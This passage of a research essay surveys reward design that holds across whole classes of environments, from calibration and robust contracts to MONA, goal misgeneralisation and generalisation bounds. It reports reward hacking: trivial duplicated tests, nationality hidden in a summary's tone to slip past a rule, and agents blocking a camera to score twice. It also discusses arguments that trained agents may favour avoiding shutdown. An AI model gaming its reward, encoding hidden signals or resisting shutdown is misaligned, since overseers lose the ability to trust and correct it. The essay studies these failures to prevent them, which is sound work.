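The approach also works when there is no single answer to be confident about. In Minesweeper, each move reveals a square that may hide a mine. When c was set to 0.5 for avoiding mines without finishing, the model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model trained only to win won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%.

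### Wrong marks and forecasts that change the outcome

The combined reward makes the model's stated confidence match the probability that the checker will accept its answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is right. Suppose the checker rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. For an answer that is 80% likely to be right, the best confidence to state is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. Damani and colleagues used only maths problems with numerical answers because marking errors could make training unstable.

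The model also needs a usable estimate of its own uncertainty. An answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, so p has to express the model's uncertainty about which. If the model cannot distinguish easy questions from hard ones, it earns the most reward on average by always stating its average accuracy in training, which will be too high when the questions get harder. In Damani and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar datasets, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

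Finally, the proof assumes that stating a confidence doesn't affect the outcome, which is true for a maths problem but not always for a forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a published forecast of a bank run, which may lead people to withdraw their money. Suppose a forecast of q makes the probability of a run 0.3 + 0.5q. A forecast of 0.6 is accurate, because the probability is then 0.6, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.24. A forecast of 1 raises the probability to 0.8 and has an expected penalty of only 0.20. The forecaster therefore does best by claiming that a run is certain, even though its probability is only 0.8.

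Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some case of this kind. If there are only two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, they can design a rule whose highest-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as they like. With more than two outcomes, their error bounds can't be made arbitrarily small. A forecast can also affect the world by guiding someone's choice of action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that predictions about each available action can't guarantee the best choice, and proposes to overcome this by making several forecasters compete.

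## What a broad guarantee costs in performance

Most of the rules described so far have drawbacks, such as the extreme reward values for tiers or the huge reward machines for some logical formulas. These drawbacks don't measure how much better a designer could have done by fitting the reward to one environment. Economists have made that comparison for contracts, which are reward rules for people.

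### Paying a fixed share

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considers an employer who sees what a worker produces but not what the worker does. In the simplest case, the employer knows of one action the worker could take, with expected output E and effort cost c. The worker may have other options, but the employer knows nothing about them, not even how likely they are. Each possible set of options is a different environment, and the employer wants a single contract that guarantees a good profit in all of them.

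Suppose the contract pays the worker a share α of output. The known option is then worth αE − c to the worker, who will choose something else only if it is worth at least as much. Effort never has a negative cost, so the worker's expected pay is at least αE − c whatever the worker does. The employer keeps (1 − α)/α for every unit of pay, so the expected profit is at least

(1 − α)/α × (αE − c) = (1 − α)(E − c/α).

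Multiplying out the right-hand side gives E + c − αE − c/α. Its slope in α is c/α² − E, which is zero at α = √(c/E). With this share, the guaranteed profit is (√E − √c)².

For E = 100 and c = 25, the best share is one half and the guaranteed profit is 25. If the employer knew that the worker's only alternative was to do nothing, a quarter share would just cover the effort, and the profit would be 75. (Carroll assumes that an indifferent worker does what the employer prefers.)

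But 75 is the profit in one environment, while 25 is the lowest profit across all of them. The table compares contracts within the same environment. Output is always 0 or 100, and the worker may also have a shortcut that takes no effort.

| Average output of the shortcut | Profit with a quarter share | Profit with a half share | Profit with a share tuned to this shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 75 | 50 | 75 |
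| 1 | 0.75 | 50 | 74.7 |
| 51 | 38.25 | 25.5 | 51 |

When there is no shortcut, the employer earns 25 less with the half share than with the quarter share. The quarter share leaves the worker no net gain from the work, so even a nearly useless shortcut wipes out the employer's profit. In the last row, the worker takes the shortcut under both contracts, so the quarter share is cheaper for the employer. The robust contract has the better worst case, but it doesn't earn the employer more in every environment.

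The last column assumes the employer sees the worker's options before choosing the share. Carroll proves that this employer can guarantee strictly more than one who must offer everyone the same contract, if the best common share is above zero. Offering a menu of contracts and letting workers pick doesn't recover the difference.

### Why a share, and under which assumptions

Carroll's main theorem is that no contract of any other shape has a higher guarantee than the best share. It rests on these assumptions:

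- The known option produces more than it costs.
- Both sides care only about expected money.
- The unknown options can have any distribution of output and any cost from zero up.
- Pay is never negative.

The proof takes any contract with a positive guarantee and replaces it with a linear contract that pays at least as much at every level of output. The worker is no worse off, so the lower bound on the worker's payoff still holds, and because pay is linear in output, that bound implies a profit guarantee at least as high as the original. The employer can then drop any fixed payment without changing the worker's choice, which leaves a contract that pays only a share of output.

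The last assumption, that pay cannot be negative, causes the entire loss in this example. If pay could be negative, the employer could let the worker keep all the output in return for a fixed fee of 75. The worker would still accept, because the known option yields enough to cover the fee and the effort, and the employer would earn 75 whatever the worker's other options were.

The theorem also covers only contracts that involve no randomness. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that whenever the best fixed share is above zero, drawing the share at random gives a strictly higher guarantee. This works because no single set of hidden options is the worst for every share. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) shows that the advantage can be arbitrarily large.

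### What each piece of knowledge is worth

Between knowing everything about the worker's other options and knowing nothing, there are many intermediate classes. For the same worker, with outputs of 0 or 100, the best shares and guarantees are:

| What the employer knows about other options | Best share | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
| There are none except doing nothing | 0.25 | 75 |
| None produces more than 20 on average | 0.31 | 68.75 |
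| Effort costs at least a fifth of expected output | 0.40 | 45 |
| Effort never has a negative cost | 0.50 | 25 |
| Some may bring the worker a private benefit of up to 24 | 0.70 | 9 |
| Some may bring the worker a private benefit of up to 75 | None works | 0 |

An employer who knows only a rough bound, such as that no hidden option produces more than 20, gets most of the benefit of tuning without inspecting any worker. Workers may also have private benefits, which are gains at the employer's expense, such as from stealing the output. If a private benefit can be as large as 75, the value of the known option after effort, no contract guarantees any profit. Carroll says that the model doesn't suit such cases.

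The guarantee also shrinks when the known option produces little more than it costs. If the effort costs 1, the employer can guarantee 81 out of a possible 99, but if it costs 81, only 1 out of a possible 19. A contract that guarantees only 1 is technically robust, but I doubt anyone would choose it over learning more about the worker.

A simple rule, such as paying the worker a fixed share of output, can reduce the employer's profit even when the employer knows everything. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example with outputs of 0, 1 and 7. The worker can do nothing, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1, or a high effort at a cost of 2. Moderate effort produces 1 or 7 with equal probability, while high effort produces 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. Paying 3 for an output of 7 and nothing otherwise is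 just enough to secure high effort, and the expected profit is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. If the employer pays a share of output instead, the share must be a half to secure high effort or a quarter to secure moderate effort, and the expected profit is 3 either way.

The loss can be much greater, since with n actions the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best share. Large losses require many actions whose outputs and costs grow exponentially from one to the next, and the worst ratio grows only with the logarithm of the spread in either outputs or costs. Dütting and colleagues also point out that fitted contracts depend on exact knowledge of the costs and probabilities, and that small errors can change them. If the employer is unsure how the output of each action is distributed, a share is again the best choice in the worst case, according to *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018).

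### Approving each step

Someone who trains a program doesn't pay the reward out of their own pocket, so there the price of a general rule is worse behaviour. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a rule against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that the designer doesn't want. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, targets hacks that take more than one step. Ordinary training credits an action with all the reward that follows it. MONA credits action a in state s only with

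r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where r is the reward for that step, and the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence the immediate result of its action, including the reward and the approval, but none to influence later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The proof uses only the diagram of what affects what, so it holds for any transition probabilities. The proof does require that the approval not depend on what actually happens after the action.

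Despite the theorem, an agent can still hack within one step, for instance by writing code that lists the expected answers to the tests, or by misleading the overseer about the current action. It can also take the first step of a longer hack by accident, if that step looks good by itself. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacks, and they state that it doesn't guarantee their absence.

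### Measured reward and true performance

MONA was tested in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and for the share of tests its code passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did much worse on a separate set of good tests.

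In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The environment was set up so that the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and their cash flow 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored about that. The model trained the ordinary way scored higher by hiding the nationality in the summary's tone, using gloomier wording for English applicants than for Welsh ones. MONA's lower score is a benefit only because the designer wanted decisions that ignore nationality, and ordinary training would have been better if the aim had been only to match the recorded decisions.

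The third environment is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, where a camera detects it and ends the run. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in both boxes and collect a reward of 2 instead of 1, though the second box cancels the value of the first. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the published data. Ordinary training led to this hack in 91.5% of runs and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA led to the hack in 0.0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

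That result used perfect approval, computed from a policy that already did the task properly. When Heath replaced it with approval from a trained classifier, the best agent never hacked but did the task in only 11.9% of runs. Training lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. An agent that rarely achieves anything has little opportunity to hack, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

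Making the approval more accurate by observing outcomes can bring the hack back. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to write summaries that steered the copy's decisions according to nationality.

### What the overseer doesn't know

In principle, MONA need not reduce performance, because the agent's policy is optimal if the approval equals the expected future return under an optimal policy. But the overseer would have to solve the environment first, as with the ideal potential in reward shaping. If the approval is the expected future return under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The loss in performance therefore depends on how much better the agent could plan than the overseer can judge. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37",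 which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

Suppose the overseer approves a familiar plan worth 5, and ordinary training would find a strange one that earns a reward of 8. MONA does 3 worse than ordinary training if the strange plan is really worth 8, and 15 better if it is really worth −10. With these values, ordinary training is better on average only if the reward is accurate more than five times out of six. In Go the reward is always accurate, because the rules define winning exactly.

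If a designer can recognise the bad plan, correcting the reward in that environment is better than either option, and it still lets the agent find strange plans that work. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They expect this kind of correction to fail once agents find hacks that people can't detect.

MONA can also involve tuning. The designer may let the agent plan a few steps ahead instead of one, which helps when the approval is inaccurate. In the camera environment, the agent failed to complete the task when the horizon was too short and returned to the hack when it was too long. The horizon could be longer when blocking the camera took more boxes, but a designer usually won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

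### Choosing among rules with the same worst case

Two rules with the same guarantee can still perform differently in most environments. Suppose the known work in the first example always produces 100, the maximum. A bonus of 50 for an output of 100, with nothing for less, then guarantees a profit of 25, the same as the half share. If the worker can also produce 60 every time without effort, the employer earns 50 with the bonus and 30 with the share. The share does better if the worker instead has two effortless options, one that always produces 90 and one that produces 100 with probability 0.51 and otherwise nothing. The employer then earns 25.5 with the bonus and 45 with the share. Carroll shows that only shares are optimal if the known work can lead to every possible output.

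The same problem arises for policies. A robust MDP has one reward but a set of possible transition probabilities, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, object that this treats the environment as an opponent, although the wind, for example, doesn't respond to a drone's policy. In their two-state example, action 1 leads from the first state to the second with probability ξ and action 2 does so with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the second state, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step and returns to the first state half the time.

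At ξ = 0, the agent never leaves the first state, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0 and all of them are optimal by that measure. Yet action 2 is better at every other value of ξ. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.5, always taking action 2 gives a return of 6.2, compared with 4.5 for always taking action 1.

Abate and colleagues therefore also require a policy to be "best-effort", which means that no other policy does at least as well for all the transition probabilities and better for some. They prove that a policy with both properties always exists if the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others. Their algorithm finds one by narrowing down the candidates:

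1. Keep the policies with the best worst-case return.
2. Among these, keep the ones with the best return under the most favourable probabilities.
3. If several remain, prefer those whose return rises fastest as the probabilities move away from the worst case.
4. If there is still a tie, prefer those whose return falls most slowly as the probabilities move away from the best case.

The tests used slippery grids where the agent had two ways to make each move. One slipped with a fixed probability, and the other with that probability or less. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, chose the way that might slip less in 21% to 23% of states when it came second in the model, and in 85% to 90% when it came first. With the extra step for favourable probabilities, the share was 100%. The extra step nearly doubled the computing time on small grids but added only about 11% on grids with 10,000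 states.

This improvement doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it helps only when policies tie exactly. If one policy has a worst-case return of 1 and a typical return of 2, and another has 0.99 and 50, the algorithm still picks the first. Abate and colleagues leave such near-ties to future work.

A designer can also remove the tie by narrowing the class. If ξ is at least 0.1 in every environment, the worst-case return is 2.5 for always taking action 2 and 1.4 for always taking action 1, so the ordinary worst-case criterion selects action 2. Measuring ξ in each environment would not improve the choice, because action 2 is best at every positive value.

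## From the best policy to the trained agent

Abate and colleagues' algorithm computes a policy from a complete model of the possible environments. A learning agent has only the environments it trains in, and it may end up with a policy far from the best one. If it does, a proof about optimal policies doesn't cover the agent's behaviour.

This can happen even when the environment stays the same. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents earned reward for keeping their needs satisfied and could also reset those needs with an easy action. Solving the task was the best policy under that reward, but agents trained with PPO learned to use the reset and stopped solving the task. A better learning algorithm might correct this mistake, but it is harder to correct an agent that behaves correctly throughout training and then goes wrong in another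 environment.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave 0. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels with a randomly placed coin, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent therefore probably picked up most of its coins in passing.

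The reward was correct in every level, because the best policy always gets the coin. But in the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same behaviour and the same reward. The failure is called goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for a goal that the designer didn't intend. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same optimal policies in all the training settings and diverge widely elsewhere, there is always a capable agent that does perfectly in training and pursues the wrong goal afterwards. The proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce that agent.

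More varied training levels help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more often in the tests.

Misgeneralisation can also occur when the training data do distinguish the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a grid where an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. Shields destroy monsters but earn no reward. In 25-step episodes, monsters are almost always present, so collecting shields is nearly always sensible. Agents trained on these episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after they had destroyed all the monsters, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained with the same reward on 100-step episodes had seen grids without monsters and behaved correctly.

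### Predicting which goal an agent learns

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for patterns in what agents pursue outside their training. Their agents learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Some then trained again with a different object as the goal. This gave 108 agents, and further training with distracting objects in the mazes brought the total to 298. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

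Nothing in training determined these choices, but they were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object and used the scores to predict which object of a new pair the agent would reach more often. The predictions were correct in 89.73% of cases. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from the first stage still influenced agents after the second.

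To explain this, Brown and Young propose a model in which an agent gives each feature a value, and an object's value is the sum over its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal as a whole reaches a target. As a simplified example, let the target be 1 and let all features be equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red plus, it already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Training adds the missing 0.5 in equal parts, which leaves these values:

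| Training | Red | Cross | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red plus only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red plus | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The agent trained in two stages prefers a blue cross to a blue plus, although its latest goal was a plus. In the experiments too, a feature shared by both goals gained value and limited the value of the new one.

The full model has 57 parameters for all 298 agents. It predicted their choices better than the simpler versions that Brown and Young tried, and a model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also worked for agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young used one kind of neural network in small mazes and trained each agent only once.

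A class-wide reward doesn't by itself determine what an agent will pursue in a new environment. That also depends on which features the network learns easily and on what the agent learned before.

### Goals that favour avoiding shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply this ambiguity to shutdown. They assume that an agent learns a reward function that may differ from the designer's. The learned reward must make the agent's behaviour in training optimal, but it can assign any value to states the agent never visited.

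Suppose the agent enters a new state where it can either shut down or move on to other new states, some of which it can visit repeatedly. All rewards are zero or positive, and the learned reward is 10 for the shutdown state and 1 for another state, X. The agent can enter the shutdown state only once, while its discounted number of visits to X is 5. Shutting down then earns 10 and going to X earns 5, so the agent shuts down.

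Now swap the two rewards. Shutting down earns 1 and going to X earns 50, so the agent avoids shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar argue that the new reward fits the training data as well as the old one, because the swap affects only states that the agent never visited. (This holds if the agent couldn't have reached those states during training. Otherwise a large reward there might have drawn it away from what it did.)

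The swap works for any state whose discounted number of visits is above 1. If there are n such states, each reward that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible rewards therefore favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% if n is 9. As the discount factor approaches 1, more states qualify and the share rises.

Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to select any of the compatible rewards. They call this a simplifying assumption, and Thorstad rejects it. Suppose you come across an unattended albino snake for the first time. You could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. The number of bad options hardly affects what you do, because you have already learned not to steal or frighten children. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations.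 A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is therefore unlikely to steal an albino one, and a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may also honour them in new situations.

I think the objection succeeds. If training picked a compatible reward at random, agents would hardly generalise. An agent in a new CoinRun level has never visited any of the level's states, so a randomly picked reward would give it no particular tendency to run to the end, yet trained agents do this reliably. Cullen and colleagues' DReST agents also kept much of their neutrality about shutdown in gridworlds they had never seen.

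But an agent can learn a general feature that is the wrong one, as the CoinRun agents did when they relied on the right-hand end of the level. Whether an agent accepts shutdown in a new setting depends on what it learned from training, which we can't determine by counting rewards.

### Safe behaviour on new tasks

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behaviour is harder to generalise than other behaviour. When a drone flies to a target in an open field, moving the target a little changes the best direction only a little. If a building is in the way, a small move of the target can switch the best route from the left side of the building to the right. An agent that has learned the routes for a few targets can then easily get a new one wrong.

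They prove a version of this for a simple kind of control problem, in which safety means coping with disturbances. The next state is a linear function of the current state, the action and the disturbance:

next state = A · state + B · action + D · disturbance.

The agent pays a quadratic cost for the state and for its actions. A matrix Q specifies the task by setting how much each part of the state costs, and a matrix R sets the cost of actions. For each Q, there is an ordinary controller, which is best on average, and a safe one, which is best under the worst disturbances of limited total size. Slutzky and colleagues compare how sharply the two controllers can change with Q. They measure this by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest possible ratio between the change in the controller and the change in Q. Under certain conditions,

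L(safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × L(ordinary).

Here ‖A‖ measures how strongly the state persists without any action, ‖B‖ how strongly actions affect it, and ‖R⁻¹‖ how lightly actions are penalised. The number α is at most 1 and depends on how the matrices are aligned. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖), which is about 17 for ‖A‖ = 0.01. For ‖A‖ = 0.25 it is only 0.67, so the theorem no longer shows that the safe controller is more sensitive.

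The factor can be very large only when ‖A‖ is very small. The state then decays quickly on its own, so the ordinary controller has almost nothing to do on any task. The proof's lower bound for the safe controller, α³‖B‖‖R⁻¹‖, doesn't depend on A. The guaranteed gap therefore grows because the ordinary problem becomes trivial, and the theorem doesn't show that the safe problem becomes harder.

The experiments are stronger evidence. In each one, an agent learned to imitate either a teacher that took safety into account or one that ignored it. The table gives the average distance between the agent's actions and its teacher's. The scales differ between settings, so only numbers from the same setting are comparable.

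| Setting | Teacher | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
| | Copes with disturbances | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 25 |
| | Avoids banned zones | 0.61 | 145 |
| | Copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| Customer-records software | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

In the last setting, a small language model learned office tasks from a much larger one. The safe teacher would, for instance, warn the user about an invalid email address before continuing. The small model copied both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks it copied the safe teacher much less accurately than the other.

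These errors don't measure accident rates, since a quadcopter can depart from its teacher's route and still avoid every banned zone. The agents also learned by imitation, without a reward, but the best route would jump from one side of a building to the other in the same way for an agent trained on a reward. An agent may therefore need more varied training with a penalty that makes safe behaviour optimal in every environment than with a reward only for reaching the target.

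### Training where the agent does worst

If rare environments reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal, training can concentrate on them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse that must find cheese in a maze. The cheese gives a reward of 1 and is in the top left corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner earns at most 0.01 less on average than the best policy. Training never finds exactly the best policy, so it might well stop at this one. If the cheese is somewhere else in every maze after training, the mouse may never find it.

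The alternative is to minimise worst-case regret. An adversary looks for mazes where the current policy has the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of nearly 1 when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

The theorem holds because the agent can see which maze it is in, so some policy is optimal in all of them and the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and also on average over any mixture of mazes. This comes close to a class-wide guarantee for a trained agent, but training has to reach that minimum, and the adversary has to find the worst mazes. The bound weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of the worst regret.

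Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze. They varied the share of training mazes that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary random sampling, the agents needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal in two kinds of maze, and about 1% in the third. Regret-based methods often worked with much smaller shares. The most advanced one, when given the exact value of the best possible return, worked at every nonzero share they tested. When no training maze distinguished the goals, it worked only if the adversary could create such mazes by editing others.

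The best possible return is rarely known exactly. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes that computing regret is intractable for many complex tasks, and proposes a better approximation. A common approximation is the agent's best return so far in a maze, minus its current average. If the agent has never done well there, this number is low even when the true regret is high. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes with keys and chests, this error caused the most advanced adversary to do worse than random sampling.

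### A guarantee about average reward

Another approach is to prove something about whatever policy training produces. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) does this for language models trained on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems and database queries. It proves a lower bound on the model's expected reward on new tasks from the same source.

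The bound depends on how briefly one can describe what the model learned. If the change to the model's parameters fits into C bits, there are at most 2ᶜ possible changes. With far more training tasks than bits, it is unlikely that any of these changes does much better on the training tasks than on new ones. For a reward between 0 and 1, m training tasks and n answers to each, the expected reward on new tasks is at least the average training reward minus

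(1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m),

with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, let C be 5,000, n be 64 and δ be 0.05. With 456,285 training tasks, the size of their maths dataset, the formula subtracts about 0.07. A model with 90% accuracy in training then has an expected accuracy of at least 83% on new problems.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model far too much for this to work. Zhu and colleagues first trained a model in the usual way, then trained a second to imitate it with very few adjustable numbers, and rounded those numbers. The result was on average 14,796 times more compressible and kept 84% to 97% of the first model's accuracy. If C were 14,796 times larger in the example, the formula would subtract about 8.4, making the bound useless.

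The method was applied to a 4-billion-parameter model in maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above that of the model before training, and within 6% to 11% of the compressed model's measured accuracy.

The bound applies to average accuracy over tasks from one source, not to each task. An agent with a guaranteed accuracy of 83% could still fail every time on a type of problem that makes up 17% of the source. The bound also doesn't rule out goal misgeneralisation. An agent that always runs to the right would pass such a test on levels where the coin is at the right-hand end.

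For a new source of tasks, the designer needs new examples that the program can check. The calculation is simpler because the model is already fixed, so C drops out. With 5,000 new tasks and 64 answers to each, the bound is about 0.02 below the measured average. But this bound, too, applies only to one source, so the designer has to know in advance where the agent will work.

### What a class-wide reward still contributes

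Shah and colleagues distinguish specification gaming, in which the designer's reward itself favours the wrong behaviour, from goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns a different goal that fits the same training rewards. A class-wide guarantee rules out specification gaming in every environment of the class, provided that the labels are right, but it doesn't prevent goal misgeneralisation. It also doesn't ensure that the agent finds the best policy, which for some tasks no algorithm can do within a time known in advance.

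The guarantee also makes some remedies easier to use. Regret-based training needs a correct reward in whatever environment the adversary chooses, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that one exists. If the reward were tuned for a single environment, the adversary could choose another where it is wrong, and the agent would learn the wrong behaviour there. A reward rule for the whole class avoids this. It also lets the designer score a trained agent in any new environment of the class and notice when the agent has learned the wrong goal.

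Some rules tolerate imperfect training better than others. In the two-route example with p = 0.1 and a penalty of 0.17, the wrong route has a regret of only 0.005, so training that guarantees a regret of at most 0.01 could still produce an agent that takes it. With the rule that tracks whether the agent has touched a bad state, the wrong route has a regret of 0.72, so the same training would exclude it.
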